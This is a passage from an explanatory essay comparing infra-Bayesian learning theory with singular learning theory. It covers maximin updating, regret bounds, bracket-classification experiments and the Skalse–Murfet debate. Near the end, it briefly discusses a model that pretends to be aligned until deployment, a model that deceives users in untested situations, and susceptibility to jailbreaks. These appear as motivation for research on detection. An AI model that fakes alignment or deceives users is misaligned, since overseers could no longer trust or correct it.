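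Mathematically, the agent plays a zero-sum game against an opponent that picks the distribution. Kosoy stresses that the opponent need not exist; it represents the agent's aversion to risks it cannot quantify. How cautious the agent becomes depends on its hypotheses. A hypothesis that allowed every distribution of rewards would always be true but useless, because the worst case would be the lowest possible reward whatever the agent did. The designer therefore needs hypotheses broad enough to be true but narrow enough to guarantee a worthwhile reward.

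### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that follows the maximin rule can go wrong if it updates a set of probability distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $90. If not, the agent learns only that it is not yellow, bets on red or blue, and gets $90 if the bet is correct. With 90 balls and a $90 prize, the expected winnings in dollars equal the number of winning balls.

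Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue wins with any blue or yellow ball, so it is worth $60 for certain. The plan to bet on red wins with any red or yellow ball, so it is worth $30 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The agent should therefore plan to bet on blue.

The agent hears that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution separately. If the urn has k blue balls, the probability of blue is now k/(30 + k), which is 0 in the worst case. The probability of red is 30/(30 + k), which is at least 1/3. A bet on blue is therefore worth $0 and a bet on red $30, so the agent switches to red. It abandons its plan even though the plan had already allowed for this information.

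The mistake lies in forgetting the yellow balls. A world with few blue balls is bad for a bet on blue, but it has many yellow balls, and the agent would have won with those. An infra-Bayesian agent carries this value forward. For an urn with k blue balls, the yellow branch contributed 60 − k dollars to the expected winnings, so the agent records 60 − k as an *offset* and adds it to whatever it can still win:

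- betting on blue: k + (60 − k) = 60, whatever k is
- betting on red: 30 + (60 − k) = 90 − k, which is 30 in the worst case

The agent keeps to its plan and bets on blue.

In general, each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale factor s and an offset b, and assigns f the value s · E_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, it restricts s · μ to the histories in which L happens, so the new scale reflects how likely L was. It then adds to b the expected reward from the histories in which L does not happen. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the values together, which does not change the order of the policies. Kosoy credits the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule in different mathematical language.

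This consistency requires an infra-Bayesian's update to depend on its reward function and on what it would have done in the branches that did not occur. The agent above, for example, could not have updated without knowing what a yellow ball would have paid. A Bayesian can work out what to believe before it works out what to want.

Kosoy also uses sets to handle environments that predict the agent, which are a special case of nonrealizability. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills an opaque box with money only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing a small sum. A standard hypothesis in reinforcement learning cannot directly represent a box whose contents depend on the agent's future choice. Kosoy's hypothesis allows the predictor to make any prediction, but assigns infinite reward to any history in which the prediction is false. An agent that plans for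 the worst case ignores those histories, so it acts as if the predictor is always right and takes only the opaque box.

The method fails if the boxes are transparent and the outcome depends on what the agent would do if it saw a full box, but the agent never sees one. Kosoy knows of two fixes, one using infinitesimal probabilities and the other using deliberate random actions, but considers both "a little hacky".

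### A different benchmark for regret

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the new agent's behaviour with a two-armed bandit. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 can change every round, and an adversary may choose it, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

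A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the two probabilities, and its choice depends on that prior. If it is certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls arm 1 and may get only 0.3. With a uniform prior over the allowed values, it expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. The example therefore shows that a Bayesian agent can choose badly if its prior is bad, but not that it would do so with a sensible prior.

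The infra-Bayesian agent sticks to arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a thousand rounds. This is reasonable if an adversary controls the rewards, because the adversary might be making arm 1 look good only to lower its rewards later. If the reward probabilities are fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gets 0.3 less per round on average than it would from arm 1, and its ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N.

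Kosoy's theorems use another benchmark. Let the true hypothesis H allow a set H(x) of distributions for each arm x. Then

infra-Bayesian regret = N · max_x min_{ζ in H(x)} E_ζ[r] − min_ν E_ν[r₁ + … + r_N],

where ν ranges over all the ways in which nature could choose from the allowed sets, including ways that depend on everything that has happened so far. The benchmark is the highest reward an agent could guarantee if it knew H. In the example this is 0.4 per round. An agent that always pulls arm 2 has no infra-Bayesian regret, even though its ordinary regret can reach 0.3N.

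Kosoy acknowledges that this is a weaker notion of regret. The agent is held to a lower standard so that the theory can rely on weaker assumptions about the world. The two definitions agree when the set has only one member.

### Learning which set is true

The agent in the two-armed example knew the allowed sets from the start. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy asks how quickly an agent can learn such sets. The agent has a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm.

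In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the timing of the traffic lights at two intersections each day, and receives more reward the less time drivers spend waiting. The residents of one neighbourhood make an average number of leisure trips that is fixed but unknown to the algorithm. Some trips are to the beach and some to the cinema, and the split varies unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. A standard bandit algorithm assumes that each timing has a fixed average reward, which is false here. Algorithms for adversarial bandits drop that assumption, but with infinitely many possible timings they require the reward to vary in a regular way from one timing to the next. Kosoy's method requires only that the average total number of trips be fixed, and lets the split vary arbitrarily.

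The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Each credal set restricts only the average outcome, and leaves the distribution around that average free.
2. The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 1,000", and not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
4. A fixed number of parameters identifies each hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on those parameters.

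The second assumption excludes a natural kind of hypothesis, that an arm's average reward is at least some amount. Kosoy shows that this exclusion is hard to avoid, because for one family of hypotheses that approach inequalities in D dimensions, any algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 this is N^0.9, which is nearly proportional to N.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts the optimism of UCB. It keeps a list of hypotheses that are still plausible and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst about what nature will do within it. It pulls the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shorten the list considerably, then removes the hypotheses that fit badly and starts again.

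This works because the agent gains something in either case. If the outcomes agree with the optimistic hypothesis, the agent gets at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, which is no lower than the benchmark. If they disagree, the agent learns. Kosoy proves that each cut removes at least 13.5% of the volume of the region that the plausible hypotheses span, so expensive mistakes cannot go on for long. The resulting bound is

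infra-Bayesian regret = Õ((R/σ) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C).

The symbol Õ means the formula omits constants and logarithms. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent equations each hypothesis imposes, and C is the range of the rewards. The number σ depends on the angle at which the credal sets meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes, and a shallow angle makes learning harder. R resembles the condition number of a matrix, which measures how much a calculation can magnify errors.

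The important part of the bound is √N, which means that with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss per round falls by a factor of about ten. When a clear gap separates the hypotheses that recommend different arms, Kosoy obtains a bound that grows only as log N. She also proves that some dependence on D_Z, σ and R is unavoidable, but leaves open whether D_W is needed.

The thesis leaves out much that a real agent would need. A bandit has no state that lasts from one round to the next, so it cannot contain a trap. The bound applies to average regret and requires the agent to know N in advance. Kosoy also ignores how much computation the agent needs, and leaves open the question of when IUCB, or any other algorithm with low regret, can run efficiently.

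### From bandits to sequences of decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much larger class of problems. An "action" can be an entire policy for a multi-step episode, and an "observation" can be everything that happens in the episode. As before, a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions, and the benchmark is the best reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis.

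They do not use the other common benchmark for adversarial problems, the best single action in hindsight, because Tian and colleagues had proved that regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length in some problems with set-valued transitions. The maximin benchmark avoids this result.

Maximin regret also rewards learning more than the two-armed example suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If arm 1's reward is exactly 0.7, a narrow hypothesis that puts it at 0.7 is true, and so is a broad one that puts it between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class must get an average reward that approaches the best guarantee of any true hypothesis in that class, which is 0.7 if the narrow one is included. The stubborn agent in the example had only the broad hypothesis. How well an infra-Bayesian agent does in a friendly world therefore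 depends on whether its class includes true narrow hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy split the agent's task into prediction and choice. For prediction, they design a kind of betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. The bettor makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, so the forecasts cannot keep conflicting with a true hypothesis.

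Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market's reward forecast is too high. Forecasts based on sets need this extra check. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never conflicts with the hypothesis, but it is always too high.

For choice, they adapt a quantity called the *decision-estimation coefficient*. It measures how much reward an agent may have to give up when its actions reveal too little to separate the remaining hypotheses. Their algorithm picks actions at random, with probabilities that keep this loss as small as possible. Over N rounds its infra-Bayesian regret is at most

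2N · dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N),

where dec(ε) is the worst-case coefficient, β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits how far they overestimate the reward in total, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow more slowly than N, the agent can learn. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret that grows like a power of N below 1.

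Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to two cases. For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, they reduce the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from D_Z² to D_Z. The other case is a *robust Markov decision process*, in which each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. With S states, A actions and N episodes of L steps each, they obtain regret of Õ(L√(S³AN)). Tian and colleagues' earlier bound grew like N^(2/3), so the new bound is better for large N.

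These results weaken the assumption of realizability but still require at least one hypothesis to be true, in the sense that nature always chooses from its sets. The sequential result also avoids traps, because every episode starts from the same initial state, so no mistake has effects beyond its episode. The theory still does not cover agents that cannot start over, as in Kosoy's example with two environments.

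The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, as Appel and Kosoy state, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √N in their setting. Part of the difficulty is learning the sets. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for a finite number of steps when the agent already knows them. But a real agent would have to learn the sets and plan at the same time, with a hypothesis class rich enough for the real world, which is why Kosoy is also looking for a frugal universal prior.

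### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in 2026. The agent stores each set as a list of its corners, as one could do for a polygon. The basic update never creates new corners, so the list does not grow as the agent learns. In a first test, using a set with a single member, the agent's choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

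The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to that policy at that threshold. The test covered the decision rule but not learning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

The most informative experiment is the "trap bandit". One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky ones the better-looking arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000 at each pull. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none and always assumed the worse of the two cases. Despite its name, the bandit contains no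 traps in Kosoy's sense, because an agent that suffers a catastrophe can carry on as before.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior (99% risky) | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, wrong prior (1% risky) | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
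| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior (1% risky) | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than the one with a correct prior. The wrong prior also affected a Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling to choose its actions more randomly, and that agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

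The prior had to be very wrong to cause this. The median regret of 9.6 fits a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull, since at that rate one pull of the dangerous arm yields 9.6 less on average than the other arm. In a safe world it yields only 0.4 more. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would avoid that arm if it thought the probability of a risky world was above about 4%. Aryal and colleagues set that probability at 1% in the prior. An even prior between safe and risky would have made the Bayesian agent cautious.

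When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with a correct prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so an agent would lose 39.6 by pulling the worse arm 99 times. But the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.015.

The implementation is much more limited than the agents in Appel and Kosoy's theory. It is stateless, meaning its actions never affect the situation it faces next, so it cannot plan over several steps. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes. Aryal and colleagues also report that its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, N, whereas Kosoy's bounds grow like √N.

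But the two kinds of regret are not comparable. Aryal and colleagues measure regret in the trap bandit against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, including whether it is safe. Kosoy's benchmark is the best reward an agent could guarantee without this knowledge. In the trap bandit, that is 0.3 per pull, which the agent gets by choosing the arm that is never dangerous. The infra-Bayesian agent earned about that much in a safe world, so it had almost no regret by Kosoy's measure.

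## What inductive bias and generalization mean in each programme

In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers (2011) offers a rule of thumb for identifying arguments that are only about the meaning of a word: bar the word and have both sides restate their claims without it. If they still disagree about a restated claim, and settling it would help settle the original argument, then the argument was about more than the word. If they can find no such claim, the argument was probably verbal.

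SLT and the LTA are the reverse case, since their researchers seem to share a subject rather than disagree about one. We can still apply the test by barring the terms "inductive bias" and "generalization" and seeing whether any common question remains.

### The claims restated

When SLT researchers speak of inductive bias, they are claiming roughly that, among parameter settings that fit the data equally well, training will more often reach those with a lower LLC. This claim is about a particular architecture and dataset, and experiments could refute it. The preference depends on the data as well as the architecture because, as Wang and Murfet point out, changing the data distribution changes the LLC of each solution.

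In Kosoy's programme, the inductive bias is the designer's decision about which hypotheses the agent starts with and how much weight each one gets. No measurement of a trained network could refute that decision, but the designer still has to justify it, because the hypotheses can leave out the truth, guarantee too little reward or take too long to compute with. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) doubts that the designer should always use probabilities, because it is not always clear what a probability means when the process that produces the data keeps changing, and a Bayesian reading "raises difficult questions about the choice of prior".

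"Generalization" also means different things in the two programmes. Watanabe's λ/n formula concerns the average loss on fresh examples from the training distribution. Kosoy's regret bounds hold in any environment the true hypothesis allows.

A learner can do well by one standard and badly by the other. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of cases drawn from the training distribution has low expected loss on fresh samples from it. But an adversary who chooses the cases can present only those in the remaining 0.1%, and the classifier will then always be wrong.

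SLT researchers also use "generalization" more broadly than Watanabe does in the formula. Wang and Murfet want to know how networks generalize "beyond their training data", which can include cases that the training distribution never produces. The formula is a proved result about the training distribution, so it does not cover those cases, which SLT researchers still hope to understand.

### Two rules for brackets

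In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The Nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

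Half of the million training strings satisfied both Equal-Count and Nested, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()`. Li and colleagues kept strings that satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, like `())(`, out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test.

They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the random seed and the amount of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On the ambiguous strings, most networks followed one of the two rules fairly consistently. One-layer networks never learned Nested. Two-layer and three-layer networks could learn either rule, and the two-layer networks leaned more towards Nested. Weight decay strengthened the preference for Nested in two-layer networks but for Equal-Count in three-layer ones, so neither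 rule was simpler for every architecture.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified familiar strings correctly but ambiguous ones by their first symbol. Li and colleagues suspect that this first-symbol rule came from an early stage of training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. A researcher who compared only the two obvious rules would not have predicted this behaviour.

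An SLT researcher asks which rule a given network will learn. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the loss terms in the free energy formula cancel. If we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior odds are n raised to the power of the difference between the two LLCs. If Nested's LLC were only 0.5 lower than Equal-Count's, a million examples would give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Nested.

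If training sampled from the posterior, such lopsided odds would lead almost every run with the same settings to learn the same rule, yet the random seed affects which rule a network learns. So where both rules appear, either their LLCs are very close, or the starting point and the order of the data matter in ways that the free energy formula leaves out. Still, Wang and Murfet changed how often networks learned each rule by using LLCs to choose the training data.

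Li and colleagues predicted the rule without LLCs, by looking at which brackets each network attended to when it classified familiar strings. Networks with attention heads that tracked violations of nesting usually applied Nested to the ambiguous strings, even though some of those heads suppressed the rule.

An infra-Bayesian designer asks what a learner should do with `())(` when either rule could still be right. Finding out which rule a network has learned would not answer this, because the people who labelled the strings may have had the other rule in mind. The answer depends on the stakes. As an illustration, a right answer might score 1, a wrong answer −10 and abstaining 0, and a Bayesian learner might be 95% sure that Equal-Count is the right rule.

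| Response to `())(` | If Equal-Count is right | If Nested is right | Worst case | Bayesian expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Valid" | 1 | −10 | −10 | 0.45 |
| "Invalid" | −10 | 1 | −10 | −9.45 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian learner answers "valid", since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. It would answer whenever it was more than about 91% sure of one rule. A learner that considers only the worst case abstains. Unlike in Ellsberg's bet, randomising does not help this learner, because tossing a coin between the two answers has an expected payoff of −4.5.

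But an infra-Bayesian learner would abstain only if its designer had put both rules into a single hypothesis. If the designer had instead made each rule a separate hypothesis, with prior weights of 0.95 for Equal-Count and 0.05 for Nested, the learner would average over them and answer "valid", as the Bayesian does.

This choice also determines what counts as low regret. Suppose the learner meets N ambiguous strings and sees the correct label after each one. If a single hypothesis lets nature switch between the rules from string to string, nobody who knew only that hypothesis could guarantee a reward above 0, so a learner that always abstains has no regret. If there are instead two hypotheses, one for each rule governing every string, the benchmark is 1 per string and always abstaining has a regret of N. A learner that abstains once and then uses the rule that matches the first label has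 a total regret of 1.

### Learning how much to leave open

In the bracket example, the designer decides in advance what to leave open. In Kosoy's "ambiguous online learning", the learner has to discover this from data. Each hypothesis assigns every case a set of allowed labels. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a moment from now, but the driver decides where within those limits it goes. In Python, the only symbol that can follow "2=" at the start of a file is another "=", but many symbols can follow "2==".

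In each round the learner sees a case and predicts a set of labels, and then one label appears. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the set leaves out that label, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

Abstaining on `())(` is similar to naming both labels, but Kosoy's rules might not accept that answer. If Nested and Equal-Count are separate hypotheses, each allows only one label for the string, so naming both is an underconfidence mistake. Naming both is correct only if the true hypothesis allows both.

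Kosoy's main result is that, with finitely many possible labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √N (up to logarithmic factors) or equals N, depending on the hypothesis class. When each hypothesis allows just one label per case, as in classical online learning, the √N case does not occur. With a class of k hypotheses, the best learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes, so choosing between the two bracket rules takes at most one mistake.

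The middle pattern arises because a learner can be underconfident without finding out. Suppose there are infinitely many cases, each labelled 0 or 1. The true hypothesis allows both labels for every case except one, for which it allows only 1, and the learner does not know which case that is. If the learner predicts that either label is possible for that case, it makes a mistake, but seeing the label 1 does not reveal the mistake, because 1 could also have appeared if both labels were allowed.

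An adversary can exploit this by presenting √N cases, each √N times in a row, and showing the label 1 until the learner commits to 1 alone. The adversary then shows a 0, and the learner has made an overconfidence mistake. If the learner commits on every case, it makes √N such mistakes. If it never commits on some case, that case may be the special one, and the learner has then made √N underconfidence mistakes on it.

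The learner can keep its mistakes close to this number by naming both labels for a case until that case has appeared √N times, always with label 1, and then naming only label 1. It makes at most √N mistakes on the special case. Each mistake on another case requires √N earlier appearances of that case, so the learner makes at most √N of those too.

The result holds for any sequence of cases and does not involve a training distribution or fresh samples from it. Kosoy does assume that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis class and leaves the nonrealizable version open.

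### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Researchers also disagree about what "generalization" covers within SLT. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize. We should expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points to predict new points poorly, yet a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts well. The network could have fitted the training images with a function that gives random answers on new ones, so something must make it unlikely to learn such a function.

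The explanation that Skalse attributes to SLT has three steps. The posterior comes to favour solutions with a low learning coefficient, these solutions compute simple functions, and simple functions generalize well. Skalse accepts the first step, which Watanabe proved, but argues that the second does not follow.

Skalse's counterexample is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters, which combine to give the coefficients of a degree-four polynomial. The learner is given one data point, (1, 1), which both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit. The constant function seems the more sensible guess, but according to Skalse the learner favours a more complicated solution, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged.

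The details of the example caused some trouble. Skalse had to change the data point and the arrangement of the parameters after readers found errors, and Murfet was not sure at first which solution had the lower coefficient. A model with a single parameter t makes the same point more simply:

f(x) = t + (1 − t)x⁴ + t²(1 − t).

At t = 1 this is the constant 1, and at t = 0 it is x⁴. At the data point the model predicts 1 + t²(1 − t), so its squared error is t⁴(1 − t)². Near t = 0 the error rises as the fourth power of the distance, so λ is 1/4. Near t = 1 it rises as the square, so λ is 1/2. With repeated observations at x = 1, the posterior therefore comes to favour x⁴. If we replace the last term with t(1 − t)², the two values of λ swap and the posterior favours the constant. Both versions contain both solutions and differ only in how the parameter enters the formula.

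Skalse concludes that a learner's inductive bias comes from its prior over parameters and from its *parameter-function map*, which maps each parameter setting to the function it computes. Watanabe's general theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they cannot explain what is special about neural networks.

### Murfet's replies

Murfet replied in the comments that Skalse was using a different notion of complexity. Skalse had in mind something like *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient λ is roughly the number of additional bits of information a learner needs to get from a parameter setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum to one within ε/2. That number depends on the model as well as on the function. Murfet agreed that we can build a model in which it takes fewer bits to refine a complicated function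 than a simple one.

He then separated two questions about generalization:

1. How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalize well at all, when classical criteria such as the BIC penalise every parameter?
2. Why do neural networks, among all such models, generalize well on the data that people actually give them?

Murfet thinks SLT comes close to answering the first question, subject to doubts about the large-data limit and the gap between SGD and the posterior. He considers existing results "far from resolving" the second. Skalse agreed that the second question was exactly the point of his criticism, and did not find the first very mysterious from a Bayesian point of view.

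Murfet did claim some progress on the second question. Watanabe has a formula for the average loss on new cases of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior:

expected loss ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν is another measurable quantity, the singular fluctuation. The formula turns the question of why networks generalize well into the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a real reduction but thought that studying the parameter-function map would lead to an answer sooner.

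Murfet and Skalse each conceded some points. Murfet said that Skalse's criticism of how proponents presented SLT was fair, and that he had met people who believed SLT had settled the second question. He thought SLT was useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, not for explaining the generalization puzzle. Skalse agreed that SLT would probably help with phase transitions. He also called his own polynomial example pathological, and thought that in neural networks a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity.

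One commenter sketched a reason for that link. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and the learner's network has four. The learner can switch off the spare unit, or split one unit's output between two units in any proportion. These free directions lower λ, and they would not exist if the data required all four units. Skalse answered that the argument assumes the world resembles the output of small networks. That seems right, but any explanation of why networks do well on real data needs some assumption about the world.

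Skalse's own explanation leaves a similar gap. He argues that if we choose a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a given function falls exponentially with the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. Another commenter pointed out that the known theorem gives only an upper limit on the probability of a complex function. That limit applies to any simple parameter-function map, including the map for polynomials, which generalize badly, so it does not explain why networks generalize better than polynomials.

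The two also discussed whether Watanabe's large-data limit is relevant in practice, which Murfet regards as a question for experiment. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives an example where the limit can't be reached in practice. A network with 256 parameters learns to output zero for every input. The true λ is 64, because setting the 128 output weights to zero leaves the 128 input weights free. But most of the ways the network's output could differ from zero barely affect the loss, so only an enormous data set would reveal them. In a simulation, the measured coefficient grew roughly as the square of log n. By the post's estimate, it would reach 64 only with more data than the visible universe could hold.

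The post still treats the measured coefficient as a good guide to how a network generalizes, but denies that the estimate reveals the exact λ of Watanabe's theorems. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that Watanabe's approximation is guaranteed only if the singularity in the loss is exact at infinite data, and that small mismatches between architecture and task can destroy the singularity. On this view, an SLT researcher can still measure a network's inductive bias, but the theorems explain less of it than they seem to.

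### Simple does not always mean short

The LTA inherits from AIXI the idea that a simple hypothesis is one with a short description. The LLC can rank programs differently than description length does, even when the learner is an ideal Bayesian and the hypotheses are computer programs. The two measures are still related, since a program with fewer relevant symbols has fewer ways to go wrong, and a bound links SLT to algorithmic information theory, the field that studies description length.

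Suppose a machine runs a program by reading its code, and misreads a certain symbol with small probability ε each time it reads it. Treating ε as a parameter turns the single program into a family of slightly faulty ones. Let the loss be the squared difference between the actual and correct output probabilities. We can then ask how fast the loss rises as ε increases from zero.

If one misreading ruins the output, the probability of a wrong output is about ε and the loss is proportional to ε². The symbol then adds 1/2 to λ, as a relevant parameter in a regular model does. If the program instead reads the symbol three times and uses the majority result, the output is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, which happens with probability about 3ε². The loss is then proportional to ε⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4 to λ.

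If two programs have equally long code and give the same outputs, the posterior can put more weight on the one that corrects its own errors, even if it takes longer to run. A prior based only on length would give them equal weight. "Simplicity" in the SLT sense thus includes robustness to small disturbances. Nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction, although researchers have found backup attention heads in transformers, which may be an example.

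If SLT researchers found that trained networks strongly prefer solutions with a low LLC, Kosoy could not conclude from this that networks approximate a prior that favours short descriptions.

### What the two senses share

When the claims are restated without the terms "inductive bias" and "generalization", it is hard to find one that SLT researchers assert and Kosoy denies. "Networks of this design usually learn Nested" and "a learner should abstain until it sees a label" can both be true, because the first is about what networks learn and the second is about what a learner should do. The programmes therefore have no hidden dispute about inductive bias.

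A million training strings don't determine how a learner should classify `())(`, or how it will classify it. Both programmes study what, besides the data, determines the classification.

For Bayesian learners the connection is mathematical, because the parameter-function map turns a prior on a network's parameters into a prior on functions. A function's prior probability is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the first prior compute it, at least approximately. This distribution over functions is a prior in Kosoy's sense, and Bayes' rule applies to it just as it would to one that a designer wrote down. An SLT researcher who estimates how the posterior divides its weight between Nested and Equal-Count is studying the consequences of such a prior.

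The correspondence does not hold for the sets that distinguish infra-Bayesianism. A posterior over a network's parameters always assigns some probability to each label for `())(`, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the label open without assigning any probabilities. The two programmes share even less of the meaning of "generalization". Both use it for performance on cases not used in learning, but they differ over which cases count and whether to judge a learner by its average loss or its worst-case regret.

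## What each programme counts as success

To call two programmes' aims "incompatible" can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

- The aims are *different*. The evidence would be results that one group counts as progress and the other does not.
- The aims *compete* for the same people and money. The evidence would be a funder or researcher who supported one programme at the other's expense.
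- The aims are *jointly unachievable*. The evidence would be an argument that success in one programme would prevent success in the other. It would not be enough to show that no single system can meet both standards, because each programme could succeed with a system of its own.

### Predicting and controlling real networks

SLT succeeds if its quantities predict facts about real networks that other measurements miss, and those facts help people control what the networks do. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) explains why both matter. Developers control a model mainly through its training data, which shape its internal structure and so its behaviour after deployment. But neither the training loss nor the model's behaviour in training reveals that structure, so a model that only pretends to be aligned could look the same as an aligned one until it is deployed.

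For new cases from the training distribution, Hoogland considers generalization "solved" for Bayesian learners, at least in the limit of large data. For other distributions, Hoogland proposes to begin with small changes. Suppose developers replace a small fraction h of the training data with data from a new source. Let φ be any property of the model that they care about, such as how often it gives in to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training). Then

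expected φ after the change ≈ expected φ before the change + hχ.

Hoogland calls χ the *susceptibility*. For a Bayesian posterior based on n examples, it works out as

χ = −n · Cov(φ, L_new − L_old),

where L_new and L_old are the losses on the new and old data, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Researchers can estimate χ by moving the parameters randomly around a trained solution, as they do for the LLC, so they do not have to retrain the model. If the parameter settings that fit the new data unusually well also tend to give in to jailbreaks, adding that data will make jailbreaks easier.

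Hoogland reports that a method of this kind predicted the effects of retraining on altered data, with results the team believes are state of the art. The approximation holds only for small changes, but Hoogland hopes that higher-order terms will cover larger ones. They seem unlikely to do so near a Bayesian phase transition. If a change in the data moves the posterior from solution A to a distant solution B, samples taken around A contain no information about how B behaves.

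Suppose two language models have the same training loss and the same scores on every safety test. SLT researchers measure the loss landscape and correctly predict that one of them will deceive its users in an untested situation. Other methods had missed the problem, and retraining on data chosen with the help of SLT removes it. This would be a clear success for SLT, but Kosoy could accept all of it and still have no bound on what the retrained model would do in the next untested situation.

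SLT would clearly fail if its measurements of large models only repeated what researchers could learn from simpler measurements. Ji and colleagues found that the Fisher information matrix accounts for nearly all of their LLC estimate. This is some evidence of such repetition, although it comes from one model and one task.

### Are correct predictions useful?

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, accepted that SLT had made some non-trivial correct predictions but denied that this showed it was useful. In each experiment, researchers could have answered the relevant questions with ordinary tests. The predictions about small transformers concerned changes so large that almost any measurement would have revealed them. Greenblatt wanted evidence about cases where people cannot simply check the answer, and thought none of the experiments resembled one.

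Murfet replied that his group ran the experiments to find out whether LLC estimates work on larger models and reflect something real, so they chose networks in which they could check the answers independently. He also argued that a theory confirmed by experiments supports far more conclusions than experiments without a theory.

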